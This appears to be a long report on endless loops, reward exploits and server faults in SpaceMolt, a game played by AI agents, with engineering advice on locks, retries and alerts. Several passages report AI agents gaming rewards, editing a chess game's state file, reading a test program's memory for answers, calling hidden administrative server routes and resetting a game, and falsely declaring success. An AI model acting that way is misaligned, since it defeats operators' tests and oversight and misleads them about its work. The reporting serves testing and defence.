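Machine-learning researchers encountered reward loops years before SpaceMolt. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, ran into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

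If finishing is worth *F* points and a loop earns *r* points every *T* seconds, looping for *H* seconds earns more points than finishing whenever *rH*/*T* is greater than *F*. An agent trained to maximize points has no reason to finish unless finishing is worth enough points.

In 2018, Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter reported two such tricks in Q*bert, an arcade game about hopping between cubes. One agent repeatedly jumped to its death and lured an enemy into following it. Killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, which replaced the one the agent had lost. Another agent completed the first level, then triggered a bug by hopping around in a seemingly random way. The cubes started to blink, the game didn't advance to the next level, and the agent collected close to a million points before time ran out.

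Newer language-model agents have also changed the score directly. In 2025, Palisade Research asked several models to beat a strong chess program and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some, including OpenAI's o1-preview, edited the file that stored the position instead of trying to win on the board. The same year, the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had searched a test program's memory for the correct answer and returned that instead of computing it. These agents didn't need to repeat anything, because one change was enough. SpaceMolt's server keeps the game state out of players' reach, so an agent limited to game commands would have to profit through the rules or a bug.

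## Commands that hang and players who get locked out

A server that mishandles a command can trap a player even if the rules of a fight are sound. On 7 April 2026, SpaceMolt fixed a fault that locked players out permanently. Anyone who tried to mine, travel, dock or trade during a battle got the error `action_pending` in reply to every later command. Ending the battle presumably didn't help, because the block came from the server's queue.

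### An action that could neither run nor be cancelled

The server tracks whether each ship is in a battle and whether its player has an action waiting for the next tick. The table shows what happened in each of the four resulting states when the player sent an ordinary command such as `mine`.

| State | In battle? | Action waiting? | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | No | No | The server accepts the command, and the player is now waiting | Same |
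| Waiting | No | Yes | `action_pending`, until the next tick runs the first action and frees the player | Same |
| Fighting | Yes | No | The server accepts the command, and the player is now locked out | `in_battle`, and the player is still fighting |
| Locked out | Yes, at first | Yes | `action_pending` every time | No command leads here |

The server had accepted an action that it would not run during a battle, and that action filled the player's only place in the queue. Nothing removed it, so the player could not move to any other state. Commands that only read the game state skip the queue, so an agent could probably still watch its ship, but it could not control it.

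With the fix, the server rejects the command before it enters the queue, so the agent's place in the queue stays empty. The agent immediately gets an `in_battle` error with a message that it must fight or flee first.

A player who sent a command and then came under attack could also have an action waiting during a battle. SpaceMolt had fixed this case on 2 April, five days earlier. Before that, a mining command hung silently when someone attacked the ship, and the server could carry out old actions after the fight, when they no longer made sense. Since that release, the start of a battle cancels any waiting action and returns the error `combat_interrupt`, including for fleet and faction members whom the server pulls into the fight.

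Together, the two releases are meant to ensure that a ship in battle never has an ordinary action waiting. The start of a battle cancels any ordinary action already waiting, and the server refuses new ones during the battle. It is unclear whether the lockout existed before 2 April or the first repair caused it. It is also unclear whether the developers affected the second repair when they reverted a bad release the next day.

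In February, SpaceMolt had a more flexible queue. Players could line up five actions, and the server checked the conditions for each one only when its turn came. An agent could send `undock`, `travel` and `mine` together before it was able to mine. Late checks are safe only if the server discards actions that fail. That version could clear the queue after a failure, and players could empty it themselves with `clear_queue`. SpaceMolt's *API Reference* for a later release doesn't list `clear_queue`. A working cancel command in April would have let locked-out players free themselves.

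A deadline would be a more general safeguard. If the server dropped every action that had waited well beyond its expected duration, even an unforeseen fault could block a player only for a limited time. But the server has to check the deadline separately from the tick. If it checked only while processing the queue, the November stall that stopped all queued actions might have stopped the check too.

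### Replies that never came

A command can also leave an agent waiting without any error. According to SpaceMolt, until 14 March, commands sent over HTTP to advance, retreat, change stance, pick a target or engage could hang for about 100 seconds, and the player could take no other action while waiting.

That is ten ticks, while an escape normally takes three under the current rules. The enemy's weapons keep firing automatically. At a 90% chance to hit, the 40-point weapon from the earlier shield example does an average of 360 points of damage over ten ticks to a ship that isn't bracing.

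The same release fixed several errors that had made requests hang, including when a player tried to jump during a battle or attack themselves. Since an HTTP request stays open until there is a result, some code paths probably never produced one. To prevent this, a server must end every request with a result, an error or a timeout.

Over WebSocket, the server acknowledges each command before running it. According to SpaceMolt's *WebSocket v2 API Reference*, an agent can attach a `request_id` to its command, and the server copies it into both the acknowledgement and the later result. If the result doesn't arrive, the acknowledgement still shows that the server accepted the command. An HTTP client that gets no reply can't determine whether the server received the request.

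A timeout limits the wait, but it can expire while a command is running normally. On 6 March, SpaceMolt (2026) raised the timeout for game actions to 60 seconds because travel and jump commands had been timing out intermittently. A standard jump then took two ticks. Under the current formula, a ship of speed 1 takes 60 seconds to jump, and it may first have to wait up to ten seconds for a tick and spend another tick undocking.

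SpaceMolt's *Connections & Sessions* now recommends that clients wait up to 600 seconds, which allows for long journeys. But an agent that uses this limit for every command will take ten minutes to notice that a simple mining command has hung. A client could set a separate limit for each command, such as 30 seconds for mining and (7 − *s*) × 10 + 30 seconds for a jump by a ship of speed *s*.

### Two routines and one wallet

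Some faults appear only when two parts of the server change the same data at once. Suppose a player has 1,000 credits and 30 units of ore. The player sells the ore for 300 credits just as the server collects 200 credits in rent for a facility. Whichever happens first, the player should end up with 1,100 credits and no ore.

Each routine reads the balance, calculates a new one and writes it back. If their steps overlap, this can happen:

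| Step | Sale | Rent | Credits in the wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 1,000 | | 1,000 |
| 2 | | Reads 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | Writes 1,000 + 300 | | 1,300 |
| 4 | | Writes 1,000 − 200 | 800 |

The 300 credits from the sale have disappeared. If the last two steps happened in the opposite order, the wallet would contain 1,300 credits and the player would have paid no rent. A player who could reliably trigger that order would gain 200 credits each time. This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the timing of operations that share data.

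A lock, also called a mutex, prevents this by letting only one routine use the wallet at a time. The rent routine waits until the sale has finished, then reads 1,300 and writes 1,100.

The lock doesn't help if the server crashes after taking the player's ore but before paying for it, which leaves the player with 1,000 credits and no ore. An atomic transaction prevents this by saving all of its changes or none, so the player has either 1,000 credits and the ore or 1,300 credits without it. But atomic saving alone doesn't prevent the race, because two transactions can start from the same old balance and both save completely. The server also needs a lock, or a database that keeps the transactions from interfering with each other.

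On 11 February, SpaceMolt fixed a crash caused by simultaneous writes to a table of players' skill experience. The server is written in the programming language Go, which stops the whole program if it detects two routines writing to such a table at once. An update to one player's skills could therefore disconnect everyone. The developers gave each player a separate lock covering skills, credits, visited systems and the captain's log, so changes to one player don't delay changes to another.

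In October, SpaceMolt began saving a pirate stronghold's order for a replacement ship together with the deduction of the materials for it. Saving them separately could have left the stronghold with neither the materials nor a ship on order.

Locks can also cause failures, because a routine may wait indefinitely for one. On 23 October, SpaceMolt fixed a server freeze that happened when two crew routines overlapped. One replenished station personnel, and the other serviced the crews of pirate and empire ships. The second routine now tries again later if the station's personnel are busy, so it no longer holds up the tick. The fix suggests that the two routines had deadlocked, though a single slow routine could also have caused the freeze. Having only one routine back off is safer than having both retry, because they could keep colliding if they retried in step.

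### Standard names for these faults

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of known types of software fault, run by the American non-profit MITRE. Four of its classes cover most of the failures described so far.

| Weakness class | Related problem on a game server |
|---|---|
| Unenforced order of steps (CWE-841) | The server queues mining during a battle |
| Unreachable loop exit (CWE-835) | An agent retries a command that can never succeed |
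| Race condition (CWE-362) | Two routines change a player's skills at once |
| Missing resource limits (CWE-770) | One participant takes up most of the server's capacity |

The April lockout fits the first class best. MITRE's *CWE-841* describes software that lets users skip steps or take them in the wrong order, which can put the software into an invalid state. One of its examples is a file server that crashed when it received a "find next" request without an earlier "find first". SpaceMolt's players were supposed to end the battle before mining, but the server accepted the mining command while the battle was still on.

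MITRE also places this class under "Insecure Design" in the 2025 Top Ten list from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. OWASP's *Testing for business logic* recommends trying actions outside the approved sequence. It also includes a separate test for functions that people can use more often than intended, which would also apply to SpaceMolt's endlessly repeatable 4,000-credit missions.

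MITRE's *CWE-835* includes a program that subtracts a bookshop's daily sales from its stock until the stock reaches a minimum. If the shop sells nothing, the stock never falls and the loop never ends, just as a fight never ends if no damage gets through. The lockout is a less exact match, because the server finished every tick normally and the loop was between the server and an agent that kept retrying. MITRE rates automated code analysis as highly effective at finding infinite loops, but a tool that examines only the server's code would probably miss one that depends on somebody else's agent.

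The University of Bamberg's *CWE-362* reproduces the definition of a race condition, which requires a period when other code can change data that a routine needs exclusive access to. In the wallet example, this is the time between reading the balance and writing the new one. The October freeze also required two routines to overlap, but it fits the class less well because the damage came from waiting, not from overwritten data.

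MITRE's *CWE-770* describes a ticket website whose menu allowed up to ten tickets per purchase but whose server accepted any number. Agents send commands directly and never see a menu, so the same mistake is especially easy to exploit on a server for agents, and that server has to enforce every limit itself.

### How retries make a fault worse

SpaceMolt advises retrying ten seconds after an `action_pending` error. This works when an action is about to finish, but a locked-out agent that followed the advice would send 8,640 useless commands a day.

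The agent can reduce this traffic by waiting longer after each failure. If it starts at ten seconds and doubles the delay up to ten minutes, it will retry about 150 times in the first day. It still needs a retry budget, a maximum number of attempts after which it stops and alerts its owner. CWE-835 includes the same remedy for a program that keeps trying to connect to an unresponsive server.

An operator can't rely on the agent to notice the loop. *Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2024) described repeated commands as one of the most common failures of language-model agents at the time, even without an attack. It also showed that an attacker could cause such loops with misleading text, and that the models were poor at detecting the attack. The reported failure rates apply to much older models, but a fixed retry budget works whether or not the model recognizes the loop.

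**Structured errors** help an agent choose what to do next. In February, SpaceMolt replaced its plain-text rate-limit messages with an error code, an explanation and a `retry_after` value in seconds. Its `action_pending` error can also name the action blocking the queue. *Handle rate limits*, from the chat platform Discord, describes another field that indicates whether a retry makes sense. Discord sets it to true for rate limits and temporary network faults, and to false for errors such as missing permissions.

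The new `in_battle` error makes a similar distinction. The old error meant that a locked-out agent should wait, whereas the new one means it should do something different. The codes have to be consistent, though. SpaceMolt's patch notes called the error for a waiting action `action_pending`, but the later reference for version 0.333.0 calls it `action_queued`. A script that checks only for `action_queued` may not recognize `action_pending`.

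**Idempotency keys** make it safe to resend a command after a lost reply. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Jumping to a named system is nearly idempotent, because SpaceMolt rejects the second jump if the ship is already there. Buying is not, so an agent that buys ten items for 500 credits, gets no reply and resends the command on the next tick may end up with 20 items and have spent 1,000 credits.

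With an idempotency key, the exchange works as follows:

1. The agent creates a unique key for the purchase and sends it with the command.
2. The server makes the purchase and stores the key with the result, in one atomic transaction.
3. If the reply gets lost, the agent resends the command with the same key.
4. The server finds the key and returns the stored result without buying anything.

The server has to record the key and the purchase in the same transaction. Otherwise a crash between them could leave a completed purchase with no record of its key, and the retry would buy the items again. SpaceMolt's documentation describes its `request_id` only as a label for matching replies to requests, so an agent shouldn't assume that reusing one prevents a second purchase. It should check its cargo and credits before retrying.

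**Random delays** keep a swarm from retrying all at once. If 200 agents fail together and each waits exactly ten seconds, they all return together. ScreepsHttpClient's *HTTP API Rate Limits* describes a client that waits a short random time before each retry in Screeps, a game people play by writing code. Moltchat Agent Commons' *Rate limit backoff strategy for agents* (2026), a wiki page, warns about retries inside retries. If an agent, its game client and its network library each make three attempts, one command can become 27 requests, and a swarm of 200 can send 5,400.

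Restarts are a common cause of simultaneous failures, and SpaceMolt restarts routinely because it releases updates often. The server warns players roughly 60 seconds before a restart. Sessions over HTTP and MCP now survive it, but WebSocket clients have to log in again. The server limits each internet address to 30 attempts a minute to log in, register or create a session, so 200 characters sharing an address need more than six minutes to return. If they all try at once, the server can block the address for repeated violations, for two minutes at first and later for up to 30.

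Automatic reconnection can also cause an endless loop when the server is working correctly. SpaceMolt allows one connection per account, so a new login closes the old connection. If an owner accidentally runs two copies of the same client and both reconnect automatically, they will keep disconnecting each other. The server closes the old connection with code 4001, and according to the guide, clients should not reconnect when they receive it.

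**Rate limits and budgets** on the server protect other players from agents that ignore all this advice. They work best when they reflect how much work each request makes for the server. Root's *Rate limits* explains that the community platform sets different limits for commands, queries and uploads, because a command may have to notify every connected member while a query often reads a single record. ArtifactsMMO's *Rate limits* describes a separate allowance for the game's fight simulator, so heavy use of the simulator needn't use up the allowance for ordinary actions.

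Limits can also shut out the wrong people. MITRE warns that if a server blocks an account after repeated failures, an attacker who impersonates the owner can get the owner blocked. Slowing everyone down avoids that problem but only forces an attacker to use more resources. Limits by internet address have a similar weakness on a server for agents, since one badly written script can get every other player on its network blocked. A group of agents spread over many addresses also gets a separate allowance for each address.

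## How agents come upon flaws, and how many they find

Agents find flaws by chance, by optimising a score, or by inspecting the server's interface. An agent finds a flaw by chance when it does something slightly unusual while pursuing an ordinary goal and the game responds wrongly. An agent that optimises a score repeats whatever raises it, and can benefit from a flaw without recognising it. An agent that inspects the interface looks for information or commands outside normal play, such as a settings page that the operator forgot to close off.

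The routes overlap, since even the boat that circled a lagoon for points must first have hit those targets by accident. What the agent does afterwards usually distinguishes them:

| Route | What the logs tend to show | How an operator could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation | The odd action occurs rarely, among ordinary ones | Repeat the task many times and count how often the action recurs |
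| Score optimisation | The action becomes more frequent once it has paid | Remove the payment and see whether the behaviour stops |
| Inspection | Requests for pages or commands that the task doesn't need | Hide the information and see whether results get worse |

SpaceMolt's developers unintentionally ran the second of these tests when they stopped giving free modules to destroyed players. The Kurarin swarm then switched to fighting for combat experience. This change suggests that the swarm's behaviour was being optimised for reward, though probably by its human owner.

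### Planted defects in an unpublished game

Researchers often plant flaws in a game because they need to know how many there are to measure what share an agent finds. Maniar and Banatt (2026) of Riot Games did this for *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, using Dogwood, an unpublished single-player fantasy game. No walkthrough exists online, so a model can't have memorised one.

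They prepared 48 quests in two versions, one with a planted defect and one without, and ran each model once on each of the 96 versions. They told the agent who gave the quest and where to start. It had to finish the quest and report anything that looked wrong, stating what it had expected, what it had observed and whether the problem blocked further play. It couldn't read the game's code. Of the planted defects, 37 broke some part of the game and 11 were design concerns, such as a quest log that gave away a twist.

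Another copy of GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the tested models, then judged each report using the code, the list of planted defects and a record of the session. Precision in the table is the share of reports that the judge confirmed as real defects, planted or not.

| Model | Time limit | Planted defects found | Reports | Precision | Unplanned bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 30 minutes | 21 of 48 (43.8%) | 36 | 91.7% | 3 |
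| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30 minutes | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 74 | 95.9% | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45 minutes | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 67 | 98.5% | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45 minutes | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 56 | 89.3% | 10 |

The judge confirmed 66 of Astra's 67 reports and couldn't decide on the other one, while Argon raised six false alarms. An operator could act on reports as accurate as Astra's without checking each one at length, provided the judge was right. The judge worked from saved evidence and didn't replay the game, and when it assessed Sol's reports, it was assessing the work of its own model.

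The ranking of the models is less certain, because Astra and Argon had 50% more time than the other two and 48 defects is a small sample. A score of 31 out of 48 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 77%, a range that includes Sol's result.

The unplanned bugs are closer to what the operator of a live server wants to find. But nobody knows how many of them Dogwood contains, so the 11 that Astra found can't be given as a percentage of the total.

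This kind of testing can be cheap. The median cost of completing the main quest with combat skipped was $0.69 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $13.60 with GPT-6 Astra. Those figures cover finishing the game, not the bug hunt. At Astra's price, 96 full playthroughs would cost about $1,300, and a single quest should take less play than the whole game.

Maniar and Banatt could also send the same model to different parts of the game by giving it a personality. An agent told to seek heroic conquest ended up confronting the Goblin King, and one told to avoid needless conflict finished the game through diplomacy. They don't claim that such agents behave like real players, but realism may not matter for finding bugs, as long as the agents don't all take the same path.

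### Bugs that only untidy play exposes

In *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) built an agent called TITAN on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and gave it ten tasks in each of two commercial online role-playing games. The tasks contained bugs that the games' developers had recorded in the previous six months. TITAN also found four new bugs.

One of the new bugs froze the game. Players could use a certain item either from the inventory or by pressing a button on the screen. Wuji, a learning agent that the researchers ran for comparison, always used the inventory, which worked. TITAN pressed the button, which put the interface into a state that the code didn't handle.

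Another flaw concerned a quest to kill six enemies, which the game sometimes marked as complete after five. A tester who kills six in a row sees nothing wrong. Wang and colleagues attribute the discovery to TITAN's tendency to interrupt what it is doing, for example by leaving the fight to gather a resource and then coming back. They describe the fault as an off-by-one error but don't give the code. The game may have added one to the count for each kill and, by mistake, one more when the player resumed the quest, so that five kills and one interruption counted as six kills.

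A third new bug let the character pass through walls and floors, because a missing file kept the game from loading the data that makes them solid. TITAN found this bug, too, by straying from the expected route.

Wuji missed the flaw even though its training rewarded it for finishing tasks and for reaching new states. It settled on the inventory and kept using it. An optimising agent is good at finding flaws that increase its reward, but a frozen game gives no reward, and once the agent has a method that works, it may never try the one that causes the freeze.

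The comparison with people supports the same conclusion. In the first game, three professional testers finished every task but found only two of the known bugs, while TITAN found nine. The testers visited 27% of the game states reached by any of the methods and TITAN visited 72%, presumably because the testers went straight to the goal. But visiting more states didn't always lead to finding more bugs. Wuji visited 63% of the states and ReAct, a simpler language-model agent, visited 50%, yet each found five bugs. In the second game TITAN found six, but the paper gives two different sets of totals for the other methods, so the size of TITAN's lead there is unclear.

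TITAN's variety came from how it explored, not from random choices, since the researchers set GPT-4o to give its most likely answer each time. TITAN kept a map of the states and actions it had already tried, favoured untried ones, and had to rethink its plan after 20 actions without progress. When the researchers removed the rethinking step, coverage in the first game fell from 72% to 55%, and the number of bugs found fell from nine to seven. About 30% of TITAN's alarms were false, which is a lot for a team to check but may be acceptable if the alternative is missing bugs.

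### Reproducing a crash that someone else found

An agent that can stumble on a flaw may still be unable to trigger it on request. In *BugCraft*, Yapağcı, Öztürk and Tüzün (2025) gave 86 crash reports written by Minecraft players to a system based on GPT-4o. The model first used the game's wiki to turn each report into step-by-step instructions. It then had up to 30 rounds to carry them out by looking at the screen and pressing keys.

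The system crashed the game as described in 26 cases, or 30%. It evidently had more trouble following plans than writing them, since it wrote a correct plan for 57 of the reports but only 22 of those plans led to a crash. The other four crashes came from faulty plans that the agent corrected as it played.

GPT-4o is far weaker than current models, so a newer agent would probably do better. Its failures are still relevant to endless play because in 11 of the 57 cases with a correct plan, the agent itself got stuck in a loop. In eight it was stuck in the game's menus, in two it kept repeating a command the game couldn't read, and in one it kept dying. An operator who asks an agent to reproduce an endless loop therefore has to check whether the loop is in the game or in the agent.

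### Agents that looked behind the game

TITAN and the Dogwood agents looked for faults because their developers had asked them to. In another experiment, agents looked for a shortcut that nobody had mentioned. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could work out cause and effect from misleading data. An agent designs a drone, tests it in up to ten batches from a supply of 200, and submits a final design. The agent's score is the share of 1,000 drones of that design that survive. Hidden conditions, such as weather that affects both damage and detection, make the obvious design a poor choice.

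During early runs, some agents' written reports seemed suspiciously well informed. Chen and colleagues traced this to a field in one of the server's normal replies. The field contained the scenario's internal name, which revealed the trap. In one session, before collecting any data on the question, the agent inferred from the name that conditions would change between the trial batches and the final test.

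Thirteen models repeated the hidden name in 20% to 62% of their final reports, and stronger models generally did so more often. On those trials, the name raised survival by an average of 18.5 percentage points compared with runs where the researchers had hidden it. For GLM-5.1, survival rose from 66% to 94%. The calculated best for an honest design was 78% to 85%, depending on the type of scenario, so a score of 94% should by itself make an operator suspicious.

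This is the test from the last row of the table above. The drop in scores is good evidence that the agents used the name. The rates are a rougher measure, because an agent could exploit the name without repeating it, or repeat it without gaining anything.

Reading the field is hardly misconduct, because the server sent it to every agent that asked what it could do. The same attention to names led SpaceMolt's first players to misunderstand a password labelled "token". But an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro went further. It often used its command line to list everything the server could do, and it then called administrative routes that returned the experiment's true settings. In some sessions it also tried to reset the game through such a route after a failed final submission.

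The probing often used up the agent's steps before the agent could submit a valid final design, and probing accounts for most of that model's runs that never ended. So an agent that stops playing can fail to finish a game even when the game has no endless loop.

Chen and colleagues fixed both problems on the server rather than relying on instructions to the agents. They masked the scenario's name in replies and removed the administrative routes from the part of the network that agents could reach. A game server has the first problem if its replies include internal labels, and the second if its administrative commands share a network with players' commands.

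### Are AI players great penetration testers?

A penetration tester attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a criminal does. In February, under the heading "AI Agents Are Great Penetration Testers", SpaceMolt compared its players to "thousands of tireless QA testers who never sleep". The closest related figure is the 28 critical issues fixed in version 0.41.0, in areas such as login, rate limits, simultaneous operations and combat.

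Those 28 came from the developers' own security audit on the server's fourth day. They show that the early code had serious flaws, but the post gives no count of the flaws that players found.

The audit didn't find everything either. It covered simultaneous operations, but about a week later SpaceMolt had to fix the crash caused by two routines writing to the skill table at once. Activity on a busy server is much more likely to trigger a fault than to lead someone to find it. Players' activity must have set off this crash, but SpaceMolt didn't state in its release notes who worked out the cause.

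How good it is depends on what the players do. If a fault appears in a share *p* of attempts, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Players made 11,173 jumps in SpaceMolt's first eighteen days, so a fault that affected one jump in 10,000 would have had a 67% chance of appearing. They destroyed each other's ships far less often. According to SpaceMolt, only one character, VoidBlade, had destroyed any. It had destroyed 12, and had also made 119 of the 158 pirate kills. A fault that affected one in 100 kills of another player would have had only an 11% chance of appearing in those 12.

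A swarm of 160 miners running the same script repeats one test 160 times. The repetition may expose a fault that depends on rare timing, but it doesn't test commands that the script never sends.

Faults in features that everyone uses surface quickly. On 11 February, SpaceMolt limited the information players receive about a star system according to their skill. Another release dated the same day restored the full information, with a note that new players could navigate again.

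SpaceMolt's *Behind the Scenes Part 3 Patch Players and Production QA* describes the players' bug reports as "frequently hallucinated". Agents in the drone experiment also made false claims. In 39 sessions, they declared success for designs that had scored, or went on to score, clearly below the winning threshold. Astra's precision in Dogwood was nearly perfect, but Astra was a strong model with explicit instructions to test, and the game attached its own record of the player's position and quest to each report. Anyone can connect any model to SpaceMolt, and most of these agents are there to play.

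Testers also look better when the code has more flaws, and SpaceMolt's developers haven't read their own code. Finding 28 flaws is much harder in a program that has 30 than in one that has 3,000, and nobody knows which is closer to SpaceMolt's case.

There is better evidence that AI can find security flaws in game software, but it comes from having AI read code. Takahashi (2026), in *Network expert Glenn Fiedler warns game programmers to fix game code vulnerabilities*, reports that in July Fiedler, until then a firm sceptic of AI, had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 review his networking libraries, which many games use. Some of the code was ten years old, and Fiedler had thought it completely secure. The review found security bugs that kept him working through the first night, and he urged other game programmers to check their code.

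Fiedler's account is one programmer's experience, and it doesn't show what an agent could find by playing. Anyone can review Pokémon Showdown's code in the same way, but only SpaceMolt's developers can see and review the code for their server. The developers' claim about AI players is plausible for faults that ordinary play often triggers, but they haven't published evidence that it holds for deliberate attacks.

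### Would these agents notice an endless loop?

None of Dogwood's seven categories of planted defect specifically covers fights that never end or rewards that never run out. Whether a good score on Dogwood predicts success with such faults depends on how soon they become visible.

A lockout becomes apparent at the next command. One of the seven categories covers actions that can leave the player unable to continue, such as destroying an item needed for a quest, so the Dogwood results are probably a fair guide to lockouts.

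A reward loop becomes visible when the game pays the same reward a second time. The Dogwood task ended once the agent had completed its assigned quests, so an agent had no reason to go back and check whether a quest would pay twice. A second payment also isn't necessarily a bug. SpaceMolt has many missions that players are supposed to repeat, so to spot the flaw there, a tester would have to judge that 4,000 credits was too much for two jumps.

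An endless match is the hardest flaw to detect. Forty-five minutes is only 270 SpaceMolt ticks. In the earlier example of a braced ship two rings from its attacker, the shield has less than a one in a thousand chance of breaking in that time. A tester would see the shield still up and couldn't tell the match from one due to end at tick 400. A faster server helps only if the agent can keep up, and a language model that thinks about each turn can't.

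Maniar and Banatt had a model convert a successful playthrough of Dogwood into a script, which finished the game in 7.6 minutes without any further calls to a model. An operator could use the same method to run a fight for thousands of turns without calling a model each turn, but only if someone already suspected that the fight might never end.

An agent can sometimes suspect a flaw without playing the match out. Dogwood's designers had in mind, among other problems, a quest item that drops 0.5% of the time instead of 50%. Getting it would take 200 kills on average, but a tester who expects it half the time should become suspicious after ten kills without one, since that would happen by chance only once in 1,024 tries. A tester who compares the 3.5 points of damage that the braced ship takes each tick with the 6 points it regains can see the problem within a minute. It is unclear how often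 agents do this arithmetic unprompted.

TITAN's rule of rethinking after 20 actions without progress might also catch such a fight. TITAN records health only as high, medium or low, so small rises and falls in a shield would mostly not register. But a hunter who needs 50 ticks to wear down a large creature could also trigger the rule.

The bigger gap in this evidence is that the agents were effectively playing alone. Dogwood is a single-player game, and Yapağcı and colleagues left out every Minecraft report that involved a server or other players. TITAN played online games but normally discarded information about other players. Some faults need at least two participants, such as two cautious ships that never close in on each other, or two characters that pass a ship back and forth to copy its modules. None of these scores measures how well agents would find such faults.

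A more relevant test could keep Dogwood's paired versions. In one version, two agents would be in a fight that can't end, and in the other, a slow fight that can end. An agent that reports every long fight would find all the planted faults, but its false alarms on the slow fights would show that it wasn't distinguishing between the two.

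## Noticing a runaway match and reproducing it

Operators can't count on agents to notice an endless loop, so they need records that reveal one. Five measurements cover most of the failures described so far:

| What to record | Simple alert rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Age of each running match | It has lasted ten times as long as the median match | Also flags slow matches that will end |
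| Ticks since progress | No ship's combined hull and shield has reached a new low for 20 ticks | New arrivals can keep restarting the count |
| Repeated actions | One owner sends a command ten times as often as usual | Honest miners repeat commands all day |
| Pending commands | A command has waited twice as long as it should take | Needs an expected time for every command |
| Credits created and destroyed, by source | One source creates more in an hour than it normally does in a day | Misses copied goods until somebody sells them |

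The server has to record a match when it starts. According to poke-env's *Saving Battle Replays*, the library produces replay files only from completed battles. An endless battle would leave no file, so an operator who calculated typical battle length from those files would miss it.

Activity is a poor measure of progress. In *Coliseum KX/Zeffo Tomb Guardian soft lock*, a post on a forum of the game publisher EA, Paladin_Xemo1 described a fight in which a droid kept stripping armour from a guardian that regained it immediately. The player left the fight running for more than half an hour, and neither unit was defeated. An alert could have caught this by checking whether the guardian's armour kept reaching new lows, but not by counting hits.

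Repeated actions can overload a server even when each one is harmless. In April, one SpaceMolt player sent 2,300 distress calls in a short period. According to SpaceMolt's *Welcome to AI Tech Debt* (2026), each call created about 25 missions asking other players to help. More than 50,000 active missions piled up, and the server ran out of memory. This incident explains the limit of one call an hour, for which the patch notes had given no reason. A rule that flagged a player's hundredth call in a day would have caught the problem at about 2,500 missions.

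The server's own code can also repeat itself. Michi (2026) reported in *Database Distractions* that a bug had made one object in Prosperous Universe write to the database in a tight loop. Michi, who develops the game, first noticed slow servers and then database problems. One of the database's three instances sometimes failed an automatic health check and shut down, so a third of all game objects had to reload, which slowed the game further. Prosperous Universe's *Problem Solving* (2020) describes an older loop, in which a company kept trying to delete an advertisement that the local market couldn't find, and each attempt stored more events. Counting database writes per object would have revealed either loop.

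Checking pending commands helps to distinguish two faults that look the same to a player. If only one player's command is overdue, the cause may be a lockout, but if everyone's commands are overdue, the queue has probably stalled.

Normal activity levels can change quickly. When the Kurarin swarm left SpaceMolt and activity fell by 56%, an alert set at ten times the old average would have been set at 23 times the new one. Totals for the whole galaxy can also hide a loop. The 634 deaths in one day that puzzled the developers were only a sixfold increase, so a galaxy-wide alert at ten times the usual number would have missed them. Counting deaths by owner would probably have caught them, because they came from one group of similarly named accounts.

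Some operators already publish figures on money creation. EVE Online's *Monthly Economic Report* (2026) for April includes the game's faucets, or sources of new currency. A monthly report is useful for studying inflation but much too slow for stopping an exploit. The April report came out on 11 May, so an exploit that began on 1 April could have run for almost six weeks before appearing in it.

### How long to wait before raising an alarm

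Suppose a server starts two fights a minute and 1% of them never end. In the other fights, the attacker hits 35% of the time, the target can't heal, and 30 hits destroy it. Every hit then brings the target to a new low. An alert set at *K* ticks without a new low gives a false alarm only if the attacker misses *K* times in a row, and the chance of this happening at least once in a fight is

1 − (1 − 0.65ᴷ)³⁰.

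The last column assumes that each endless fight sets off one alarm.

| Ticks without a new low | Time at ten seconds a tick | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 seconds | about 950 a day | 3% |
| 15 | 150 seconds | about 130 a day | 18% |
| 20 | 200 seconds | about 15 a day | 65% |
| 30 | 300 seconds | about one every five days | 99% |

Waiting 20 ticks instead of 10 delays the alarm by 100 seconds and removes about 98% of the false alarms. Waiting 30 ticks removes nearly all the rest. The better choice depends on what the alarm does. If it only saves a copy of the match, 15 false alarms a day do almost no harm, but that is too many if it wakes a developer or stops the fight.

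Real ships also heal and retreat, which would cause more false alarms. An endless fight can also delay the alert, because a few lucky hits may bring new lows. In the earlier example of the braced ship two rings from its attacker, the 20-tick alert would still usually go off within ten minutes.

### What SpaceMolt records, and for how long

On 18 February, SpaceMolt began logging every battle tick by tick and let people browse and replay the logs. A participant who suspects a fight is endless can therefore check the logs to see whether a shield keeps falling and recovering, instead of asking the developers for data.

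The credit log of 28 June records a reason for each change, such as a fare, a tax or a refund. SpaceMolt's release notes for that day show why these reasons matter. When a member cancelled several of a faction's buy orders at once, the server had been paying the refund into that member's wallet instead of returning it to the faction. A check on total credits would have missed this because the error didn't change the total.

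Goods were harder to follow. Until another release that day, the action log did not record moving a single item between personal and faction storage. Someone investigating copied goods could have seen the money from the sale but not how the goods reached the seller.

On 24 October, SpaceMolt cut the time it keeps battle replays from 30 days to 14. The notes give no reason, though tick-by-tick logs take up a lot of space. A shorter record makes rare faults harder to find. If a fault appears at random once every 20 days on average, a 30-day record has a 78% chance of containing an example, and a 14-day record has a 50% chance.

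The release that caused a fault also becomes harder to find. At the autumn's release rate, 30 days of replays covered about 170 releases and 14 days cover about 80. If the oldest replay already shows the fault, an investigator learns only that it began earlier. An operator can avoid much of this loss by keeping a permanent copy of any match that sets off an alert or appears in a bug report.

### Impossible fuel in Prosperous Universe

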